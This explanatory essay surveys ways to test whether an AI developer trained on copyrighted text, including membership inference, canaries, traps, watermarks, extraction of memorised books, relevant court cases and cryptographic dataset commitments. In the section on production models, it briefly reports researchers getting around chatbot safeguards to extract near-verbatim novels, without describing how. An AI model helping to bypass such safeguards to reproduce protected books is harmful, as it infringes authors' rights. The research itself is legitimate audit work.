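Zhao and colleagues propose generating the missing texts. They fine-tune a language model on part of the author's work so that it imitates the style. They cut the remaining work into passages of at most 64 tokens, split each passage in two, and use the model to write a new second half. The author's second halves are the suspect set and the imitations are the unused set, so both versions of each second half follow the same opening words.

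Imitations still differ from real writing, so the researchers train two classifiers to tell them apart. The first uses only the text, while the second also uses membership scores from the suspect model. If the second classifier does better, the extra information in the scores should come from the model's training and not from flaws in the imitation.

On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unused ones. With a threshold of 0.05, it also correctly classified the used and unused texts in all 16 parts of the Pile on which it was tested. Four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, close to the threshold. The method made no false accusations in 17 trials, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 16 percent. Without the two-classifier step, the method made an accusation whether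 or not the developer had used the texts.

The objection about publication also still applies when imitations are used. Other websites may have quoted the author's real sentences, but nobody has quoted the imitations, so a model trained only on the quotations could favour the real sentences. The text-only classifier would not reveal the reason.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for estimating what share of an image collection the developer used. The method needs no real unused data, but it too makes a substitute, using a second image generator, of a different type from the suspected one, to produce a variation of each image. Generated images have telltale fine detail, so the method also passes the originals through part of the second generator to give them similar flaws. It then computes membership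 scores for both sets and estimates what mixture of used and unused images would explain the originals' scores.

The researchers tested five image generators with 1,000 suspect images each. For the four that build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds text, the estimated share was off by an average of 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the statistical estimator. For the fifth, a diffusion model, which forms an image by gradually removing noise, the average error was 22 to 28 points. The test took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas an earlier method would need more than 1,500 hours to train just one imitation of the suspected model.

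These figures don't cover the case that matters most to an innocent developer, because Łapacz and colleagues left out collections of which the developer had used nothing. They reasoned that ordinary dataset inference already handles those collections. The method therefore has no measured false positive rate, and anyone who must first establish that there was any use again has to find an unused set. The researchers motivate the estimate with American fair use law, which considers how much of a copyrighted work someone used. The share of a collection used is a different measure, since a developer that took one photograph in ten may have taken the whole of each.

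### Ranking a random marker

A publisher can avoid the search for an unused set if it prepares before publication. The random markers that Zhang and colleagues accept as evidence, known as canaries, make this possible. The publisher draws a marker x from a set X of possible markers, all equally likely, and puts it in the article. Later it computes the model's loss on every marker in X and ranks them from lowest to highest. If x is among the k lowest, the publisher concludes that the developer trained on it. The false positive rate then has a simple limit:

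Pr[ rank of x ≤ k, given that the model did not train on x ] ≤ k / |X|

To prove this, take any model whose training did not depend on which marker the publisher drew. It assigns a loss to each marker, and at most k markers can rank among the k lowest. Since the publisher drew x at random from |X| markers, the chance that x is one of them is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over the models that training might have produced.

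The test doesn't require retraining the model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's own draw. The model may behave strangely on a few markers for reasons unrelated to training on them, but the publisher is unlikely to have drawn one of those. The markers it did not draw serve as the unused set, and they come from the same source as x.

Suppose the publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to an article. There are a billion possible identifiers, so if the true one ranks among the 1,000 lowest, the false positive rate is at most

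1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in a million

Calculating a billion losses would take a lot of compute, but a random sample of the alternatives is enough. If the true identifier has a lower loss than 999,999 randomly drawn ones, the probability of this happening by chance is again at most one in a million.

The publisher can also pool many weak results, which amounts to dataset inference with a sound comparison group. If it draws a separate marker for each of 100 articles and the developer used none of the articles, each true marker has an even chance of landing in the better half of its ranking. The chance that 70 or more do so is about 1 in 25,000.

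The proof assumes that the publisher drew the marker at random, with every candidate equally likely, and did so before querying the model. The first assumption fails if an editor picks a number that looks random, redraws until the result is pleasing, or uses serial numbers, which may be easier for a model to predict than other numbers. A judge will also want evidence that the draw came before any query. A dated archive copy of the page or a record of the draw deposited with a third party would help.

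The other assumption is that the draw can affect the model only if the developer trains on the marked article. This fails if other people repeat the marker, for example by citing the article by its identifier or reprinting it on another website with the identifier included. A developer that never visited the publisher's site may then still train on the marker. The name "Harry Potter" would fail this condition even if Rowling had drawn it at random, because many other people write it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a meaningless string that only web crawlers are likely to read, such as one hidden in the page's code.

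### Markers that a model will remember

The k/|X| limit applies only to false accusations. The test may still miss a developer that did use the article, because a nine-digit number that appears once among a billion documents will probably leave no measurable trace.

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the equivalent for AI. They inserted made-up sequences into 7,500 public-domain books, one sequence per book, repeated up to 1,000 times. The books then became part of the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights, which trained on 3 trillion tokens. Two existing tests could hardly detect books without traps, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. The best of three tests on the traps compared the model's loss with that of another model:

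| Length of trap | AUC, repeated 10 times | AUC, repeated 100 times | AUC, repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even an AUC of 0.75 is too low to establish whether a single book was in the training data, but it is high enough for a publisher that can pool a hundred independent traps. However, a 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books themselves. Unpredictable sequences worked better than predictable ones, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65.

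Readers would not tolerate these repetitions in print, but a website can hide them. Meeus and colleagues placed a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a common crawler collected it. A news publisher could spread the repetitions over many articles, but the shared trap can then show only that the developer used some of those articles.

Repeating a trap also makes it easier to lose when developers remove duplicates. Most developers look for duplicate documents, so a trap inside a unique article survives, but a program that looks for repeated passages would delete nearly all the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly so that such a program does not recognise them. According to the paper, these should survive current quality filters, but an informed developer could remove them on purpose.

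A watermark hides the marker in the wording. In one version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a random seed divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the publisher's text uses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A model trained on enough of this text will also use green words more often. The tester counts the green words in the model's output and calculates how likely the excess would be by chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, this test can give high confidence even if only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked.

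*LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) finds the hardest words to predict in each sentence and replaces them with synonyms that are even harder to predict, such as "speedy" for "quick". Models memorise such words better. In the paper's experiments, reaching a p-value below 0.05 required about six marked records, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. The conditions were favourable, because the larger models were only fine-tuned on the marked text and the smaller ones were given a further round of training on it. LexiMark chooses its synonyms by a rule, so the k/|X| limit does not apply to it.

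A publisher could restore the limit by tossing a coin to choose between two suitable synonyms at 30 places in an article, which gives 2³⁰ (just over a billion) possible versions. But anyone who quotes the article will repeat its synonyms, so this marker is less independent of other people's writing than a hidden string is.

German and colleagues argue that developers can easily find and remove random strings and lookalike characters. Synonyms are harder to spot, and the ones LexiMark planted survived small edits. But if a developer had another model paraphrase every document before training, that would replace many of the chosen words and drop any hidden strings, even if the developer didn't mean to destroy evidence.

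Planted markers don't help with copies made before the markers were added. A publisher that adds markers to its online archive today can test models whose developers copy the archive later, but not a model trained on last year's copy, or new models from a developer that keeps using the old copy. Most of the books and articles in current lawsuits were published without markers, so their owners have to rely on other evidence.

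### The order of a benchmark

Some collections contain a random choice, such as the order of their items, that can serve as a marker even though their makers never intended it as one. A benchmark is a set of test questions for comparing models, usually published as a file with the questions in a certain order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses that order as evidence of whether a model trained on the file. If the order carries no information, there is no reason for a model that never trained on the file to assign it a higher probability than any other order. A model that did train on the file may have memorised which question follows which.

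The simplest version computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then in m random orders:

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders with a higher probability) / (m + 1)

This is a rank test that uses possible orders instead of possible markers. With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so strong evidence requires a lot of computing. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into about 50 pieces and shuffle the questions within each piece. They measure how far each piece's published order scores above the average of its shuffles, then run a t-test on the differences.

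They tested the method by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. Further experiments put the detection threshold at about four copies. They then examined four public models and found little sign of widespread contamination. The clearest exception was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which they considered borderline because they had run many tests.

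The test assumes that all orders were equally likely before publication. Numbered questions, or questions sorted by subject, violate this assumption, because a model can assign a higher probability to a sensible order without having trained on the file. Oren and colleagues checked for such problems with a model trained only on medical papers, and they urge benchmark creators to shuffle their questions and say so publicly. A developer can defeat the test by shuffling the questions again before training.

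Most rights holders cannot use the document-order test. Newspaper articles, for example, are published in date order, but a developer that collects them as separate documents will normally mix them with the rest of its corpus, so the model is not trained on them in that order.

### The order of a training run

That mixing leaves its own trace, because a language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuning does not erase the difference. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this difference to test whether one model derives from another, for instance whether a company has fine-tuned someone else's model and passed it off as its own. The title compares the model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows through the new.

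The owner of the original model takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability that the suspected copy assigns to each one, and correlates these probabilities with the texts' positions in the training run. If the owner shuffled the training data at random and the suspected copy is in fact independent, any correlation is due to chance, and the probability of one at least that strong can be calculated exactly. The test does not need a set of texts left out of training, because the same texts in a different order serve as the comparison.

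The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test has to pool many texts. The strength of the evidence is roughly

z = r × √n

for a correlation r over n texts. A correlation of 0.01 is worthless over 10,000 texts, where z is 1, but overwhelming over a million, where z is 10.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Three of the versions that came closest to evading detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also worked when the researchers could see only the model's output text and had to estimate the probabilities. When they could not query the model and had only text it had already written, one version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but required retraining copies of the original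 model on reshuffled data.

The experiments also exposed a false statement about training data. Researchers often use Pythia-2.8b-deduped to study training, and according to its documentation, it learned from a version of the Pile without duplicates. But its probabilities correlated with the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

A rights holder, such as a publisher, can use the test to extend a case from one model to another. If there is good evidence that the original model was trained on the publisher's articles, proof that a second model derives from it links the second model to those articles too. The test requires the original model's training order, which developers usually keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless part of its data, such as the Wikipedia pages, and let an outsider run the test on that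 part.

An auditor could use the same correlation to check whether a training record belongs to a given model, but only with some assurance that the recorded order is genuine. A dishonest developer could sort a false list by the model's losses and produce a strong correlation. The test also would not reveal missing documents, because deleting the publisher's articles from the list would not change the order of the remaining texts.

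## Recovering training text from the model

A publisher whose articles carry no markers can try to recover the articles from the model. The publisher gives the model the opening of an article, lets it continue, and compares the result with the real continuation. If a long stretch matches word for word, the model most likely trained on that text. Researchers say that a model has memorised a text when its weights hold enough information to reconstruct it, and they call it extraction when the model produces the memorised text.

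### Why a long match is strong evidence

The usual test takes 100 tokens of a text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50, which come to about 37 words. The probability of this is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to those 50 tokens, so it depends on the average loss L over them:

p = p(token 51) × … × p(token 100) = e^(−50 × L)

In the earlier example of the flood article, the average loss was 2.2 for models that had not trained on it and 2.0 for models that had. The chance of generating a 50-token continuation exactly is then about 2 in 10⁴⁸ for the first group and 4 in 10⁴⁴ for the second. In practice, neither would ever produce the passage, even though membership inference might tell them apart. To produce it once in a thousand attempts, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average.

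A model can also reproduce text it has never seen, if the text is predictable enough. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the later ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length could therefore be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, it completed 0.74 percent of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

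The prompt can also supply the text that the model outputs. Any good chatbot will repeat a sentence when asked to, whether or not it trained on it. The problem is less obvious when a method searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 to output a famous hockey quotation, and then a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

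*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of a copyrighted book, and people preparing lawsuits asked the memorisation researcher A. Feder Cooper whether they could cite it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that they should not rely on that figure. The figure counts any run of five matching words, found anywhere in the book. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, and the experimenters sampled 100 answers to each, producing roughly 100 times as much text as the book. They reported no comparison with books the models had not seen. Cooper does accept the unbroken matches of hundreds of words in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as genuine extraction.

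### Measuring how much of a book comes out

Several measures are in use, and a percentage means little without knowing which one produced it.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Continuation probability | The chance that the model, given 50 tokens, produces exactly the next 50 |
| Coverage | The share of a book that lies in at least one 50-token continuation whose probability exceeds a threshold |
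| Longest span | The number of words in the longest matching block |
| Near-verbatim recall | The share of a book that the model reproduces in the right order, in long blocks with only small deviations |

To measure coverage, the tester supplies the real text before every continuation. High coverage shows that the weights contain the book in pieces, but not that someone could extract the whole book. Recall comes closer to showing that, because the tester supplies only the opening.

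*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of each of 200 books can be extracted from 14 models with published weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent probability of generating its continuation. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49 percent of *The Alchemist*. For most of the 200 books, the figure was below 2 percent.

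The following figures use a stricter threshold of 1 percent. All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, coverage | *Sandman Slim*, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

An average does not show these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3. A developer could truthfully cite that figure while the model held almost all of one plaintiff's novel. In the most extreme case, the researchers gave this model the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, with only the chapter headings supplied along the way. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

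Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they have safeguards against reciting protected text, and their APIs often give no token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried 13 books on four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied a book's opening, asked the model to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get around the safeguards. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter*:

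| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Even 4 percent of this book is about 3,200 words, far too many to be a coincidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama was already known to have memorised. None of the four models could continue the opening of a novel published in July 2025, after they were trained.

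Extraction is strong evidence of inclusion here because the gap between used and unused books is so wide. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Llama on a 2025 novel. Outside the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability as high as 1 in 10¹⁵, compared with their threshold of 1 in 1,000. A comparison book that is slightly easier or harder to predict could invalidate a dataset inference test, but it would hardly account for a difference of twelve orders of magnitude.

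A claimant with access to token probabilities can find evidence of memorisation even in passages too improbable to extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. For each pair, they removed quotations of older works from the later book, took its highest continuation probability as a threshold, and counted the passages in the earlier book that exceeded it. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, although 100,000 attempts per passage would extract only 12.3 percent of it word for word. At a thousand attempts a second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take longer than the age of the universe to extract. Because each threshold is the highest value in a single comparison book, its false positive rate is unknown.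 A court would also have to accept that the later book is a fair comparison.

### What a failure to extract means

If the publisher extracts nothing, it has learned almost nothing about whether the developer used its articles, because a model may reproduce very little of a text it trained on. All three models in the table trained on *Sandman Slim*, but hardly any of it was extracted. Its author, Richard Kadrey, was a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Meta won. Pythia trained on *Harry Potter* and could reproduce almost none of it.

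The amount of text recovered also depends on the method. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 percent with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80 percent with 800. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found memorised text that exact matching misses by also counting continuations with small deviations. In commercial systems, a refusal can hide what the model has memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and Ahmed and colleagues noticed that it sometimes refused a request and later granted the same one.

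### The text without its source

Extraction can show that a passage was in the training data but usually not where the developer got it. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from the model. These included verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 Barack Obama speech, both of which Coates quotes. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote.

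If other sites have copied a newspaper's paragraph, recovering it from the model doesn't show that the developer took it from the newspaper. The newspaper should test passages that appear nowhere else, preferably many from the same article. Recovering a whole book in order makes it very likely that the developer had a full copy. Purchased and pirated copies contain the same words, though, so only other evidence, such as download records, can show how the developer got the book.

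A model can complete a passage verbatim even when that exact passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the sequences. When the researchers also deleted every passage that shared any five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

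Liu and colleagues looked up the origin of some of the surviving sequences, and for each one they found near-copies that had escaped the deletion. After the strictest deletion, the remaining sequences were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model independently composing the same prose. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the exact-copy deletion on another model, notes that many of its memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

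Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that texts with near-copies in the data should not count as unused. The disagreement is largely about this definition. Either way, the experiment does little to weaken a match of several hundred distinctive words as evidence that the model was trained on the text or a near-copy. But if the developer has sworn that a particular file was never in its corpus, such a match does not prove that the developer lied.

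Liu and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit the gap. They took recent texts, such as a news article, and created up to 2,000 altered copies of each by replacing random tokens or changing the case of letters. After fine-tuning on these copies, models could complete the original text, even though it shared no long run of tokens with the fine-tuning data. An auditor who searched that data for exact matches would wrongly clear the developer.

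### Do the weights contain a copy?

Courts have considered memorisation mainly to decide whether the model is an unlawful copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German collecting society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Its evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November 2025 the court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this memorisation is itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

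The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, both in the model and in its outputs, and to pay damages. OpenAI must also disclose how far it had reproduced them and how much revenue it had earned from doing so, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Evidence from a chatbot's answers therefore led to an order for information that only the developer holds. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending when the same court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. That ruling was not final either. In the Suno case, GEMA also had the company's admission that it had used the song "Forever Young" during development, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports.

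The High Court in London reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. The judge rejected this, writing that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy". Getty's argument, as William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, was that making the weights would have infringed its copyright. Getty had not claimed that the model stored its photographs, so the judgment does not reject the kind of evidence that GEMA presented. An English court could still rule differently on a language model that reproduces a novel.

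Getty had also abandoned several claims in its closing submissions. At a later hearing, transcribed in the National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge had the order state this so that nobody could suggest the court had decided those claims. She also let Getty appeal on the "infringing copy" point. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

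The effort needed to extract a passage matters more for liability than for proving that the passage was in the training data. A passage that appears once in a thousand attempts can still show that the model trained on it. But Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that the case for holding the developer responsible for an infringing output is stronger if a simple request produces it, as in Munich, than if a plaintiff's lawyer obtains it with hundreds of prompts. They also think memorisation claims are poorly suited to class actions, because what a model has memorised varies from book to book, even among books by the same author.

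## Fixing a dataset in advance with cryptographic commitments

Membership tests and extraction are applied to a finished model. A developer that expects questions about its data can instead publish a commitment, a short value computed from the dataset, before it trains the model. If it later opens the dataset to a judge, an expert can recompute the value and see whether anyone has deleted articles since.

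### Hashes and salts

The value comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one comma in the input gives a completely different output. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, or recover an input from its output except by guessing.

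To commit to a document m, the developer draws a random number r, called a salt, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

To open the commitment c, the committer reveals the salt r and the document m, and anyone can recompute c. *A2-DIDM* (Xie, Gai and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the two properties a commitment needs. A commitment is binding if no feasible computation can find a different pair of salt and document that gives the same c. It is hiding if someone who sees c cannot tell which of two documents of equal length was committed.

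A hash without a salt is binding but often not hiding. Suppose a record consists of a known name and a secret nine-digit number. There are only a billion possible records, so a computer that hashes a million of them a second will find the right one within 17 minutes. Public text such as news articles is also exposed, because a rival could download the web, hash every page and look for matches. A secret, random 256-bit salt prevents both attacks because the attacker would have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible.

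### One value for a billion documents

A separate commitment for each document would make a very long list. A Merkle tree reduces the list to one value by hashing the hashes in pairs. For eight documents, the developer computes:

- eight leaves: h1 = H(r1, d1), and so on up to h8
- four hashes of pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), then h34, h56 and h78
- two hashes above those: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78)
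- the root: H(h1234, h5678)

The developer publishes only the root. To prove that document 3 is in the dataset, the developer gives the verifier the document d3, its salt r3 and the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier computes h3 from d3 and r3, then h34, then h1234, then the root. If the result equals the published root, document 3 was in the tree, because a forger would have had to find two inputs with the same hash.

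Each extra level doubles the number of documents a tree can hold. Thirty levels can hold 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) documents, so an inclusion proof for a corpus of a billion documents needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. These hashes reveal nothing about the other documents as long as every document has its own salt. *Trust but Verify* (2021) uses this design for transport data.

A leaf can also cover facts about a document. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), these are its source, its licence and a hash that identifies the preprocessing. The developer then can't invent a licence after a lawsuit begins, though it could have entered a false one when it made the commitment.

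### Proving that a document is absent

With the tree described above, a developer would have to open every leaf to prove that an article is missing. If the developer sorts the leaves by hash value, it needs to show only two, as *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) explains. To use small numbers, suppose the hash of the flood article is 5,310. The developer shows that leaf 40 holds 5,280 and leaf 41 holds 5,342. The two paths to the root also show each leaf's position, so the verifier can see that no leaf lies between them.

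This works only if all the leaves are in order. A dishonest developer could put the article's hash in the wrong place, say at leaf 7, and the two neighbours would look the same. Someone therefore has to check the order of the whole tree. An auditor could do this with only the hashes, which take up about 32 gigabytes for a billion documents.

Salts also complicate proofs of absence. If every document has its own random salt, the publisher cannot work out where its article would belong in the order. Without salts it can, but every absence proof then reveals two real hashes, and anyone can test guesses against them. The developer could instead compute all positions with a single secret key and prove each time that it used the key correctly. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) outlines, as future work, an absence proof that would reveal nothing more about the dataset's size or structure.

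### One changed character

An absence proof covers one exact string of characters. If the corpus holds the flood article with an extra space or a cookie notice at the end, that version has a different hash, so the developer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. Converting all text to lower case and stripping punctuation before hashing removes trivial differences, but an excerpt in a blog post, a reworded version or a translation would still have a different hash.

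But a model may learn much the same thing from these versions as from the original text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compares the changes that different documents would make to a model's weights, and reports that translations act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A developer could train on the German translation of an English article and still prove that the English text was not in the training data.

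Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much text matching misses. They searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that set the same task as a benchmark question in different words. They then applied the filters that developers use to remove test questions. For one programming benchmark, the best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the duplicates they had found, and all the filters together removed 10.9 percent. For another, all the filters together removed 0.6 percent.

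A customer worried about leaked exam questions should therefore give little weight to a proof that the exact questions are absent. The result matters less for copyright, which protects wording, because many of these duplicates have only the task in common with the original.

### Fingerprints that tolerate changes

Developers have their own reasons to look for near-copies, because duplicates waste computing power. A common tool is MinHash. The program cuts a document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, hashes every run and keeps the smallest value. It repeats this with perhaps 100 different hash functions, and the 100 smallest values form the document's fingerprint. The chance that two documents have the same value at any one position is

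J = (runs that occur in both documents) / (runs that occur in either)

This is because every run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two values agree only if that run occurs in both documents.

A 500-word article has 496 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the Jaccard similarity (J) between the two versions is 491/501, or 0.98. If a different 500-word page quotes 100 words of the article, the two share 96 of their 896 distinct runs. J is then 0.11, so a search for near-copies would miss the quotation.

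For excerpts, a better measure is the share of the article's runs that occur in the other document, which is 19 percent here regardless of the page's length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds of check in one developer's pipeline. The developer looks for duplicates with exact hashes, then MinHash, then the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. To keep out test questions, it deletes any training document that contains at least 30 percent of a question's 13-token runs.

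Liu and Sharma design their record of the training run so that it can be searched for excerpts. For every batch, the record holds a secure hash of the data and a second, simpler hash of every window of L consecutive tokens, with L set to 32 in their example code. A publisher can hash each window of its article in the same way and look for matches, which would reveal a quotation of 32 tokens or more even inside an unrelated document. Changing one token in every 32 would defeat the search.

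A fingerprint that lets outsiders compare texts cannot be hiding, because anyone who has a text can test whether it is in the corpus. The simpler hash in Liu and Sharma's formula could reveal even more. Neighbouring windows differ in only two tokens, so someone who had the raw values in order and knew the formula's constants could solve for the tokens.

Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, attacked two systems that relied on such fingerprints for privacy. One was FLoC, a since-dropped Google advertising scheme that turned a user's browsing history into a short fingerprint. Using lists of films as a stand-in for websites, they reconstructed at least 10 percent of the history for at least 30 percent of users. Longer fingerprints make comparisons more accurate but also leak more information.

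### Comparing two secret collections

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their collections have in common without showing each other the rest. In one classic version, the publisher chooses a secret number a and the developer chooses a secret number b. They work in a number system where nobody can feasibly recover the exponent from the result of raising a number to a secret power.

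1. The publisher turns each article into a number x by hashing it, and sends xᵃ.
2. The developer raises each of these to the power b and returns xᵃᵇ. It also sends yᵇ for each of its own documents, in random order.
3. The publisher raises the developer's values to the power a, which gives yᵃᵇ, and looks for values that occur in both lists.

The publisher learns which of its articles are in the corpus and how many documents the corpus has. The developer learns only how many articles the publisher checked. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* that private matching is already in everyday use, for example to find a user's contacts on a messaging service or to check passwords against known breaches. At 32 bytes per document, the developer would have to send about 32 gigabytes for a billion documents, which is manageable.

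Either side can cheat by entering the wrong collection. The developer can leave out the disputed articles, so it must also prove that its values come from the dataset it committed to. The publisher can enter pages it doesn't own. A competitor posing as a claimant could enter much of the public web and obtain a list of the developer's sources, which is the trade secret the protocol should protect. A court could prevent this by having a neutral expert approve the claimant's list.

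This version finds only exact matches. In the fuzzy version, each item is a point with several coordinates, and the other party learns which of the developer's points lie within a set distance of its own. It therefore receives the matching points themselves, as well as learning that a match exists. Comparing 10,000 articles with a billion documents pair by pair would take ten trillion comparisons, so the protocols first select the pairs that might be close.

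Hao and colleagues report a protocol up to 145 times as fast as an earlier one for points with two to eight coordinates, but its overhead still roughly doubles with each added coordinate. For points with 16 to 64 coordinates, they have to assume that no two points in the same collection are close on any single coordinate. A web corpus with many similar pages is unlikely to meet that condition. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage, with efficiency problems that hinder practical use.

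A publisher could instead apply the exact protocol to short sequences of tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, a billion documents contain about a trillion such sequences, and the developer's list grows to about 32 terabytes.

### Dates and signatures

A commitment is useless if the developer made it after the complaint arrived. The developer can prove the date by entering the root in a public log where no one can alter existing entries. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests a blockchain or the kind of log that records website security certificates.

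Even with a log entry, the developer can make two commitments, one to a corpus with the publisher's articles and one to a corpus without them, and later open whichever suits it. Binding prevents a party from changing a commitment, but not from making several. A regulator that relied on commitments would have to require a single root for each model, registered under the model's name before training starts.

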